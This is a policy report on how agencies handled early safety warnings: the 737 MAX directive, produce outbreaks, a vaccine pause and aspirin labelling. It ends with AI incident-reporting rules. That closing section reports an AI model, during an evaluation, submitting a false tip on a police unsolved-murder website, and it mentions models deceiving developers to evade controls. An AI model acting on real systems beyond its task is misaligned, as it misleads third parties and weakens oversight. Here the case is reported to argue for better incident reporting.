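For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, engineers leave out the number of exposed occupants (EO) and use a guideline of 0.02 instead of three deaths, so a small airliner doesn't pass merely because it has few seats.

These guidelines don't require the FAA to act, and its managers may consider other factors. The formula has no term for the cost of a measure, and no separate term for the chance that engineers have identified the wrong fault. Managers consider cost later, when they decide how soon a correction is "reasonably practical" given maintenance schedules and the supply of parts.

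After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's risk assessment method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance relied only on single best estimates and did not fully account for their uncertainty. According to the National Academies, if a quick review finds an urgent danger, the FAA acts first and does the full calculation afterward, as it did with the MAX.

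### What the 2018 directive told pilots

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. One faulty sensor had misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA issued its emergency AD on 7 November, the day after Boeing sent airlines a similar bulletin. The order warned that a false reading from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and that the aircraft might hit the ground. It listed nine signs, including a shaking control column and airspeed readings that disagreed. If the stabilizer (the horizontal part of the tail) moved without a command and any of these signs appeared, pilots were to follow the existing checklist for a runaway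 stabilizer.

The order did not mention MCAS or require any training. A draft had named the system, but an FAA manager told engineers to remove the name, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later told the committee that a name missing from their manuals might have confused pilots in an emergency. The agency wanted them to recognize the runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS.

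That is a reasonable argument about what a crew should read during an emergency, but pilots could have learned about MCAS on the ground. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the list of signs did not point clearly to an MCAS failure. The signs also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which would slow the crew's diagnosis. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, so the FAA's reason for leaving it out applied for only three days.

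The FAA had identified the right danger within nine days, so p in the formula was high. The weak point was s, the share of the harm that a page in the flight manual would prevent.

### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers completed a risk analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX using the agency's TARAM method. They estimated that without a fix to MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over about 30 years, even with the emergency airworthiness directive in force. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the FAA later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive.

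Most of the 15 forecast crashes would have happened long after July 2019. The FAA had to decide whether to ground the aircraft for the months before the fix, when far fewer would be flying than in later years, so the forecast total makes the case for grounding look stronger than it was.

A rough calculation from the FAA's figures gives the risk for those months. It assumes that each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years and that the 387 in the fleet in March 2019 would fly for the seven months until the fix. The FAA had assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The formula multiplies its inputs, so changing that assumption changes every result in proportion.

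| Pilots assumed to fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the fix | Expected deaths before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15 | 0.02 | About 5 |
| 10 in 100 | 150 | 0.2 | About 45 |
| 50 in 100 | 750 | 1.2 | About 230 |

The FAA's assumption implied about a 2 per cent chance of another crash before July. Five expected deaths would exceed the draft handbook's guideline of one expected death for preventing a second airline accident. However, the FAA was using the 2011 handbook at the time, so exceeding the draft guideline doesn't show that it broke its own rules.

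It is also unclear whether a grounding would have passed the cost test. The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which would put the benefit of a grounding at about $50 million. FedEx expected to lose $175 million in a single quarter without its roughly 29 MD-11s, so grounding hundreds of MAXs for seven months would probably have cost well over $1 billion. But the case for grounding depended largely on a guess about how many pilots would fail, because if half of them would, the benefit rises to about $2.3 billion.

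Cheaper measures needed much less evidence. The FAA could have named and explained MCAS in the directive and required a simulator session on the failure. Nobody can know whether this would have saved the next aircraft, but it would have cost far less than a grounding and might have prevented some of the same harm.

### The second crash

On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people aboard. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the Lion Air crash.

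Within two days of the second crash, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. They acted because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed minutes after takeoff, less than five months apart. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes. On the evening of 12 March it said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft."

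The next morning Boeing showed the FAA that the two flight paths were similar. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS operates only when they are. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

The FAA's wait did no harm, and the expected harm over three days was small. But on 12 March the agency did not know that the evidence would arrive the next day. If nobody can say when better evidence will come, H has no limit, and the case for a temporary grounding is stronger.

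The December decision is harder to defend by saying that investigators still lacked a cause. Dickson told a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause at the time, but he later wrote to the committee that the FAA had already decided MCAS needed a design change when it issued its directive. The FAA had therefore already found a hazard, and it did not need to know the probable cause to go further.

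### The assumption that failed

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the December estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. There was already evidence against this assumption from 2012, when one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA about it.

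One simulator session cannot establish a failure rate, but it should have prompted more tests. The pilot was a professional tester, and an airline crew would unexpectedly face several alarms at once. In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not accounted for those alarms when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

The FAA could also have compared the estimate with experience. The estimate was an average of one crash every two years as the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft. But one crash had already happened within 20 months of the MAX's approval, when only about 240 were in service. That crash could have been bad luck, but it was a reason to doubt the estimate. In the draft handbook, the FAA now tells engineers to check their results against past events. It also recommends recalculating with higher and lower values when an input, such as human reliability, is uncertain.

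Even if the estimated average of one crash every two years was correct, the next crash could have happened within a week. The calculation also could not show whether a better directive would have helped more pilots, or how much risk passengers should bear while Boeing rewrote the software.

The estimate also could not help managers who had not seen it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the committee could not establish which senior leaders knew of it. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reported that the FAA later declined to discuss the estimate with the National Academies panel.

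### Precaution or weighing costs?

Supporters of precaution would say that the FAA should not have relied on such a number. Early estimates are often poor, and the company that supplies much of the data has reasons to be optimistic. Waiting too long is also a worse mistake than grounding aircraft needlessly, because an airline can recover from a grounding, while a delay can lead to deaths like those on flight 302.

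This argument has no obvious stopping point, because every aircraft might have an undiscovered fault. Precautions can also do harm. A warning against all vaping could send people back to cigarettes, and a grounding could lead travelers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. Supporters can reply that precaution needs a trigger, such as an accident that could plausibly happen again, and a date for review. The best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, already has limits of this kind. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for "cost-effective measures."

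One argument for weighing costs is that the regulator has limited time and staff. In the draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers not to inflate estimates to allow for uncertainty, because this could divert resources from greater dangers. Another argument is that an explicit calculation is easier to criticize. The committee could attack the figure of one pilot in 100 because FAA engineers had used it in a formal analysis. The committee would have had no figure to test if managers had simply judged the risk acceptable.

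But a precise number can be based on a guess, as it was here, and managers may trust the number more than they would trust the engineer's opinion behind it. The remedy is to show how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. The National Academies recommended that the FAA adopt a written procedure for taking uncertainty into account.

Precaution is most useful for handling inputs that nobody can yet estimate, while choosing among measures is where weighing costs helps most. In December 2018 the FAA could have worked out how many crews would have to fail to justify a grounding, then tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator to see how many did. The test would have cost little and could have changed the decision, and the FAA had more than three months to run it before the second crash.

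## What happens when early advice is wrong or comes too late?

The FAA's 2018 directive on the 737 MAX identified the right danger but did too little about it. Early advice can fail in other ways. Investigators may name the wrong source, as they did in two food-poisoning outbreaks. A warning about a real danger may itself cause harm, as some feared when US agencies paused use of a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Or officials may wait too long, as they did before warning about the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome, a disease that can kill children.

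### Tomatoes, then peppers

In May 2008, health officials in New Mexico told the CDC about a group of people infected with *Salmonella* Saintpaul, an uncommon type of the bacterium. By late August, laboratories had confirmed 1,442 cases in 43 states, the District of Columbia and Canada. At least 286 people were hospitalized, and the infection may have contributed to two deaths, according to the CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008).

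Investigators first interviewed 19 patients in detail to get ideas about the source. They then ran a case-control study, comparing what ill people ate with what similar healthy people ate. They found that 88 per cent of the ill people had eaten raw tomatoes in the week before, compared with 64 per cent of the healthy people. The odds ratio was 6.7, where 1 means no link and higher numbers mean a stronger link. This estimate was rough (the plausible range was 1.9 to 36), but no other food was as strongly linked to illness. On 3 June officials advised people in New Mexico and Texas to avoid certain raw tomatoes, and on 7 June they extended the advice nationwide.

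The study had not covered jalapeño or serrano peppers, because only five of the 19 patients had mentioned eating any peppers other than bell peppers. People easily forget an ingredient chopped into a sauce. Those who eat jalapeños in salsa usually eat tomatoes with them, so illness caused by the peppers can be wrongly attributed to the tomatoes.

Later studies gradually separated the two.

| Study and start date | Food | Ill people exposed | Healthy people exposed | Odds ratio |
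|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several states, 26 May | Raw tomatoes | 88% | 64% | 6.7 |
| Texas restaurant, 20 June | Salsa with raw tomatoes and raw jalapeños | 95% | 28% | 62.3 |
| Texas restaurant chain, 24 June | Salsa with canned tomatoes and raw jalapeños | 100% | 85% | 7.5 |
| 29 states, 26 June | Pico de gallo (a fresh salsa) | 28% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Minnesota restaurant, 30 June | Raw jalapeños | 89% | 11% | 62.0 |
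| North Carolina restaurant, July | Guacamole with raw tomatoes and raw serranos | 100% | 37% | 8.7 |
| Households in the Southwest, 11 July | A raw jalapeño in the home | 63% | 40% | 2.9 |

The Texas chain provided the most useful clue. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* explains that the chain's canned tomatoes were an unlikely source because canning kills *Salmonella*, and that raw jalapeño was the only ingredient its salsa shared with the first restaurant's. The chain's statistical evidence was weak because most healthy customers had also eaten the salsa, but the Minnesota restaurant soon provided much stronger evidence. On 21 July the FDA reported finding the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from a Texas distributor.

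Investigators might not have identified the peppers earlier even with better questions. When they asked people in the Southwest what they had eaten, they found no link with jalapeños. They found one only when they asked what food had been in the house.

Officials issued the first national warning about jalapeños on 9 July, 32 days after the national warning about tomatoes. Until then, people who followed the advice gave up tomatoes but could still eat the peppers. Officials did not lift the tomato warning until 17 July.

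The first warning was a reasonable response to the evidence and may have been partly right. The CDC still considered tomatoes a possible source early in the outbreak, because all 33 restaurants with a cluster of cases had served them raw and four of the restaurants had not served raw jalapeños. But the FDA could not trace the suspect tomatoes to a common source, and nobody ever found a contaminated one, as the Pew Charitable Trusts noted. It is harder to justify keeping the tomato warning for another eight days after the evidence against jalapeños was good enough to act on.

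### What the tomato warning cost

Estimates of the growers' losses vary widely, and most come from the industry. Florida's growers put their losses at $60 million or more and the national total at $140 million or more, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *No U.S. Aid for Tomato Growers*. Pew cites more than $100 million for Florida alone. The Florida Tomato Growers Exchange claimed $500 million, according to *An Analysis of the First-Order Economic Costs* (Meyerson, 2009), a student paper at New York University. That figure is not believable as a loss of sales that summer, because Florida's whole annual crop was worth $500 million to $700 million and its main season was ending when the warning came.

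The losses fell mainly on growers and field workers, who were least able to spread them. Meyerson tested the share prices of 25 large food companies. Only one company's price made a statistically significant move when the FDA issued the warning, and only one other's did when the FDA lifted it. With that many tests, chance alone would produce two or three such results. A restaurant chain could leave the tomato out of a sandwich, but a grower with a ripe field had to either pay to pick fruit that nobody would buy or let it rot. Some let it rot, and field workers paid by the day lost their wages.

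Crop insurance would have covered an FDA recall, but the FDA had only issued a warning, so the tomato growers received nothing. Attempts to get money from Congress failed. Growers in three states then sued, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property and owed them compensation. They lost because a safety warning is not a taking, according to Food Safety News' *Tomato Growers Lose 'Takings' Lawsuit Against FDA*.

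That rule makes sense because an agency that had to pay for every mistaken warning might hesitate to issue the next one. But making growers bear the whole loss gives their industry a strong reason to oppose early warnings. A separate public fund would reduce both problems by compensating growers without charging the agency.

### Cucumbers, then sprouts

The European Union paid growers from such a fund three years later. On 19 May 2011 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, noticed a rise in bloody diarrhea and in hemolytic uremic syndrome (HUS), a complication that can destroy the kidneys. The cause was a rare strain of *E. coli*, O104:H4. *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks* counts 3,842 cases in Germany, including 855 of HUS, and 53 deaths. A later review, *Public Health Research Resulting from One of the World's Largest Outbreaks*, gives 55 deaths.

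The advice changed quickly:

- 25 May: federal agencies warned against eating cucumbers, leaf lettuce and tomatoes.
- 26 May: tests on Spanish cucumbers found genetic traces of *E. coli* that produces the same kind of toxin, and Hamburg's health authorities publicly named the cucumbers as a source.
- 31 May: Hamburg announced that the bacteria on the cucumbers did not match the patients' strain.
- 5 June: investigators named sprouts as the suspected source.
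- 10 June: laboratory tests found the outbreak strain on sprouts, and the agencies withdrew the warning about the other vegetables.

The test correctly showed that the cucumbers carried a dangerous kind of *E. coli*, which was a good reason to take those batches off sale. But that kind has many strains, and nobody had yet shown that the strain on the cucumbers was making people ill. *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak* reports that further tests ruled out any connection to the outbreak.

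Like jalapeños, sprouts were easy to forget. Only about a quarter of the patients in one case-control study remembered eating them. So investigators found groups who had eaten at the same restaurant and asked the kitchen what went into each dish. Customers who had been served sprouts were about 14 times as likely to fall ill, and sprouts could account for every case in the groups.

The probable origin was a shipment of fenugreek seeds from Egypt, according to *Interventions for preventing diarrhea-associated hemolytic uremic syndrome*. *Lessons Learned From Outbreaks of Shiga Toxin Producing Escherichia coli* notes that laboratories never isolated the strain from the seeds, so even the final conclusion about the origin rests partly on tracing deliveries.

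Spanish producers estimated their losses at €200 million a week, and Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole European Union. The World Health Organization (WHO) later put losses to farmers and industry at $1.3 billion. The mistake about cucumbers did not cause all of this, because the federal warning covered several vegetables and shoppers would have been nervous anyway. The European Union set up a €210 million fund for growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, courgettes and sweet peppers, which covered about a quarter of the WHO's figure at the exchange rate of the time.

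It is less clear that the mistake led to more deaths. New illnesses peaked on 22 May, three days before the first warning, and people usually fell ill about a week after eating the sprouts, so most victims had caught the infection before the authorities said anything. Correct advice on 25 May would have spared some people, but detecting the outbreak a week earlier would probably have spared more. Detection was also slow in 2008, when the genetic fingerprint of a patient's *Salmonella* typically reached the national database 17 days after symptoms began.

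### The ten-day vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended that US clinics stop giving the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died. By then, clinics had given about 6.8 million doses.

Clots of this kind with low platelets are so rare that even six cases were more than doctors would expect. European regulators had also just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The US agencies also needed to warn doctors quickly, whether or not the vaccine was to blame, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

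By the end of the ten-day pause, the agencies had found 15 cases in about 8 million doses, all in women, and three deaths. The rate was about seven per million among women under 50 and about one per million among older women. The agencies judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed this risk and let clinics resume with a warning. The hazard proved real, and the FDA sharply restricted the vaccine in May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths.

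The pause did little harm in one respect, because this vaccine made up less than 5 per cent of the doses given in the United States and two other vaccines were available. However, it needed only one dose and was easy to store, so clinics often used it for people who were hard to reach twice. Many critics also feared that a pause would frighten people away from all COVID-19 vaccines.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In a poll that April by KFF, a health policy research group, 46 per cent of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69 per cent for each of the other two vaccines. But *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* uses two large online surveys and concludes that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. In those surveys, the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and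 during the pause, then leveled off.

Both findings can be true, since people may avoid one brand and accept another. But the surveys also found that people made less willing by the pause were less inclined toward every vaccine, so some of the damage did spread beyond the paused brand. The rise in hesitancy is hard to interpret because, as willing people got vaccinated, the remaining unvaccinated group would have become more hesitant on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

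It is also unclear how saying nothing would have affected trust. News of the clots would probably have come out anyway, and people would then have learned that the agencies had known.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Reported cases in the United States peaked at 555 in 1980. Of the patients under 18 reported from 1981 to 1997 with known outcomes, 31 per cent died, according to Belay, Bresee and colleagues (1999), in *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997*.

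By 1980 there was evidence that aspirin and other salicylates (the family of drugs it belongs to) were involved in Reye's syndrome. In one comparison the CDC published, 97 per cent of children with the syndrome had taken salicylates during the earlier illness, compared with 71 per cent of other children. Aspirin makers objected that the early symptoms of the syndrome might have led parents to give more aspirin, in which case the disease would explain the drug use. The CDC's data already counted against this, because the children had taken the drugs before the vomiting that marks the start of the syndrome. A difference in fever did not explain the link either.

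In 1982 the Surgeon General advised against giving salicylates such as aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox. The evidence was "sufficiently strong to justify this warning," according to the CDC's *Surgeon General's Advisory on the Use of Salicylates and Reye Syndrome*. In June that year Richard Schweiker, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that aspirin bottles would carry a warning. He withdrew the plan in November.

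The industry had lobbied hard. It funded a pediatricians' group that sued to stop the FDA's information campaign (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992, *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*). But some of the resistance was on medical grounds. On 8 November the American Academy of Pediatrics asked for a delay until the evidence was more conclusive.

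The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987) reports that James Tozzi, an official at the White House budget office, recalled telling the FDA, "You have not made your case." In the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Source Watch* (2016), Tozzi denies having rejected the rule and points out that Secretary Schweiker withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since a secretary can withdraw a rule that the budget office has criticized.

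The government then began a new study. In its pilot, 97 per cent of the 29 patients had taken salicylates, compared with 23 to 59 per cent in four groups of other children. In January 1985 the Institute of Medicine, which was overseeing the work, recommended steps to protect the public before the full study was finished, according to the CDC's *Reye Syndrome*.

The department asked manufacturers to add labels voluntarily. The share of children's aspirin on store shelves that had a label rose from 9 per cent in July to 58 per cent in October, according to HHS's *Aspirin Relabeled* (1985). Labels became compulsory in mid-1986, four years after Schweiker's proposal.

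### How many children died because of the delay?

The published figures measure different things. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that led the campaign for labels, counted cases and deaths during the delay. Sidney Wolfe, who directed its health research group, gave Congress an updated count in March 1985. Source Watch repeats a *Washington Post* article's claim that almost 200 children died. *Proceed with Caution* (Mahon, 2006) cites statistician Joseph Gastwirth's estimate of how many cases an earlier warning could have prevented.

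| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 361 cases, 113 deaths | All reports, December 1981 to October 1983 |
| Wolfe | Over 610 cases, 175 deaths | All cases from the start of 1982 to March 1985 |
| Source Watch, from the *Washington Post* | Almost 200 deaths | Deaths in the years before labels |
| Gastwirth, cited by Mahon | About 100 cases | Cases that FDA warnings in 1982 might have prevented |

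The first three figures include every child who fell ill or died, but a label would not have protected all of them, because some parents would not have read it and some had already heard the advice. Gastwirth's estimate comes closest to measuring the effect of the delay. If 31 per cent of those 100 patients died, the delay led to about 30 deaths. This figure is rough, and it is well below the numbers campaigners used.

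Soumerai and colleagues found that much of the decline in Reye's syndrome came before the compulsory labels. Cases fell sharply in 1982, when newspapers and medical journals first covered the link with aspirin heavily. The timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the fall, but doctors were also prescribing less aspirin to children. Switching to acetaminophen was easy because it was just as cheap and available.

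The CDC reported that cases fell steadily between 1981 and 1984 among children under 10 but not among those aged 10 to 19. Teenagers often take medicine without asking a parent or doctor, so a warning on the bottle might have helped them most.

A label was also very cheap, and a safe substitute was sold alongside aspirin. The evidence in 1982 was easily strong enough to justify a label, even if it would not have justified banning aspirin.

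### Why the three failures need separate remedies

An agency that names the wrong source needs better evidence to identify the right one, such as the restaurant recipes. An agency worried about the side effects of its advice needs to offer people an alternative, as the CDC did when it told former smokers not to go back to cigarettes during the EVALI outbreak. When an agency has already waited too long, gathering more evidence may prolong the delay. The new study of aspirin improved the science, but it also gave the government a reason to postpone the warning label.

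One case can involve more than one of these failures. The tomato warning probably named the wrong food, and the warning about peppers came late.

Wrong warnings also attract more attention than late ones. Tomato growers knew what they had lost, and they could hire lawyers and appeal to Congress. Nobody can identify the roughly 100 children who would have stayed well if the label had come in 1982. An agency that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to wait too long.

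### Does an early statement bias the rest of the investigation?

Once investigators have publicly named a suspected cause, they may look harder for evidence that supports it and find it embarrassing to change their minds. There is some experimental support for this worry. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. The examiners did not recognize the prints and were told that they came from a well-known mistaken identification. Three now found that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people is a very small sample, but the examiners were experienced and were judging the same prints as before.

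The tomato investigation offers weaker evidence. According to a Produce Safety Project report described in *Salmonella scare bungled, study finds* (Walker, 2008), poor coordination between agencies may have unfairly kept attention on tomatoes. But investigators still found the peppers. Within about two weeks of the national warning, they were comparing whole restaurant meals rather than testing tomatoes alone. German investigators cleared the cucumbers in five days.

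The aspirin industry used the objection to argue against warning parents, claiming that publicity would bias the government's new study. For example, parents who had heard the publicity might be more likely to remember giving a sick child aspirin, and doctors might be more likely to diagnose Reye's syndrome in a child who had taken it.

In January 1985, the Institute of Medicine could not be certain that releasing the pilot results would do no harm, but public opinion did not appear to have impeded the pilot itself. Investigators can also use evidence that does not depend on memory. Belay and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the patients with a reported blood test had detectable salicylates. There was no healthy group for comparison, so this doesn't prove the link, but it shows that parents' reports of aspirin use were not simply false memories.

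Publicity also made it harder to find enough cases to study. Researchers had planned to collect at least 100, but so few children developed the disease as aspirin use fell that the main analysis covered only 27. The head of the government's task force said 200 cases would have been "just impossible." An industry representative wanted the study to continue anyway.

In principle, investigators can identify a hazard without saying what caused the harm or who is to blame. Health officials acted on aspirin without knowing how it might trigger the disease, and *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* points out that regulators can reduce a drug's risk before anyone can explain it. Similarly, Hamburg officials could have announced that some cucumbers carried dangerous bacteria and that they did not yet know whether the cucumbers had caused the outbreak.

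The NTSB could ask for a helicopter route to be closed because that would work whatever had caused the Washington collision. But a food warning works only if it covers the right food, so officials have to name a suspect food. Shoppers and foreign governments will then avoid its producers, however carefully officials phrase the announcement.

Cautious wording can also make a warning hard to follow. In 1985 government broadcasts told parents that "some studies suggest a possible association with medicines containing salicylate or aspirin." Soumerai and colleagues criticized such messages as too scientific. Officials who are uncertain about the cause can still say clearly what to do. A better version would have been: "Do not give aspirin to a child with flu or chickenpox. We do not yet know exactly how it may cause harm."

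### How to correct a warning

The agency that issued a warning should withdraw it publicly and say which parts no longer apply. When the FDA lifted its tomato warning on 17 July 2008, it said tomatoes were safe to eat but the source of the outbreak was still unknown, as Meyerson recounts. Shoppers could not tell whether the warning had been a mistake or the contaminated tomatoes were no longer on sale. Officials did not know whether tomatoes had carried the infection in May, but they had no reason to suspect those on sale in July. The German agencies did better on 10 June 2011, when they cleared the salad vegetables and confirmed the warning about sprouts.

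The agency should also give its reason for changing its advice, so that people can distinguish new evidence from outside pressure. In October 1983 the FDA shelved 470,000 pamphlets about aspirin after a meeting with the industry. The original pamphlet said that, according to many medical experts, the apparent link "cannot be ignored." The replacement said that some experts questioned the studies. The Los Angeles Times' chronology mentions no new finding between the two versions. When the agencies ended the vaccine pause, they published the number of cases by age and sex, which a woman under 50 could use to choose a different vaccine.

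A correction also has to reach the people who acted on the warning, which is harder than spreading the warning because corrections are usually less newsworthy. Only 66 per cent of people in the two online surveys knew about the vaccine pause, even though it dominated the news. About a fifth of those who received the vaccine afterward said nobody had told them about the clotting risk, although only 30 people answered that question. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, also found gaps in people's understanding of the CDC's messages.

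Officials therefore need to send the correction through every channel that carried the warning and contact the shops, restaurants and distributors that stopped selling the product. Publishing an accurate list is not enough. In 2008, buyers sent back California tomatoes even though the state had been on the FDA's list of safe sources since the national warning began.

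## Who could issue an urgent recommendation after an AI incident today?

No government appears to have an equivalent of the NTSB for AI. Agencies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom could each do part of the NTSB's job, and lawmakers have begun to require developers to report some incidents. But a small incident in Philadelphia in 2026 stayed hidden for so long that no agency could have acted early.

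On 18 July the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip through a form, indicating that it might know something about one of the cases. Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

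The NTSB published its urgent recommendations on the Washington collision in about half that time. The remedy in Anthropic's case was also simpler. In October the company announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would have prevented the tip regardless of why the model sent it. Anthropic could have done this in July if anyone had noticed the tip. The decision can be quick once somebody looks. Anthropic stopped a separate set of cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing their transcripts, although the earliest incidents in them dated from April.

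The tip did no known harm. If it had reached a detective, though, the police might have spent days on it, and no outside body could have warned them.

To issue an urgent recommendation, a body must learn of the incident, obtain enough evidence to conclude that a hazard exists, and be free to publish. If the recipient refuses to act, somebody also needs the power to compel it.

| Body | Does it hear of incidents? | Can it obtain evidence? | Can it publish a warning? | Can it compel action? |
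|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center for AI standards (CAISSI) | If companies tell it | By agreement | Yes, but it has stopped publishing its reports | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes, the gravest ones | Mainly the developer's own report | Its main duty is a yearly summary | No, but the state can seek fines for failing to report |
| New York's AI office, from 2027 | Yes, the gravest ones | Mainly the developer's own report | Its main duty is a yearly report | No, but the state can seek fines for failing to report |
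| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Yes, if they involve cybersecurity | Mostly by agreement outside government | Yes | Only federal civilian agencies |
| EU AI Office | Yes, serious ones | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, subject to confidentiality | Yes, through the European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | If companies tell it, or through its own tests | By agreement | Yes | No |

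### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

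New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk," to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for these reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code that summer, but Meta refused.

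| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider learns that its model was involved |
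| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code: other serious harm | 15 days | The same |
| NTSB rules for aircraft operators | Immediately | The accident or listed incident occurs |

Aviation deadlines can run from the event itself because a crashed aircraft is hard to overlook. Under AI laws, they run from when the developer finds out, so a developer that rarely checks its records can meet a 72-hour deadline months after the incident. A shorter deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police unless Anthropic had also found the tip sooner.

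The Philadelphia tip also appears to fall well outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened, either death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The only case that doesn't require harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and it counts only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

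The NTSB's threshold for reporting is much lower. An aircraft operator must report a failure of the flight controls even if the pilots land safely and nobody is hurt, so investigators can learn of a hazard before it kills anyone. A comparable rule for AI would cover a model that acts on real websites without permission, even if the result was trivial.

A separate part of the EU Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident to a national authority once they establish that the system caused it, or a "reasonable likelihood" that it did, and they may send an incomplete report first. This suits early action because providers do not have to wait for proof. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, some until 2028.

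Reporting an AI incident to a government office does not ensure that anyone else is warned. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The emergency office may pass a report to other officials, but the law does not make it responsible for alerting other developers whose models might have the same fault.

### The American and British institutes

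The US body closest to an AI investigator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence."

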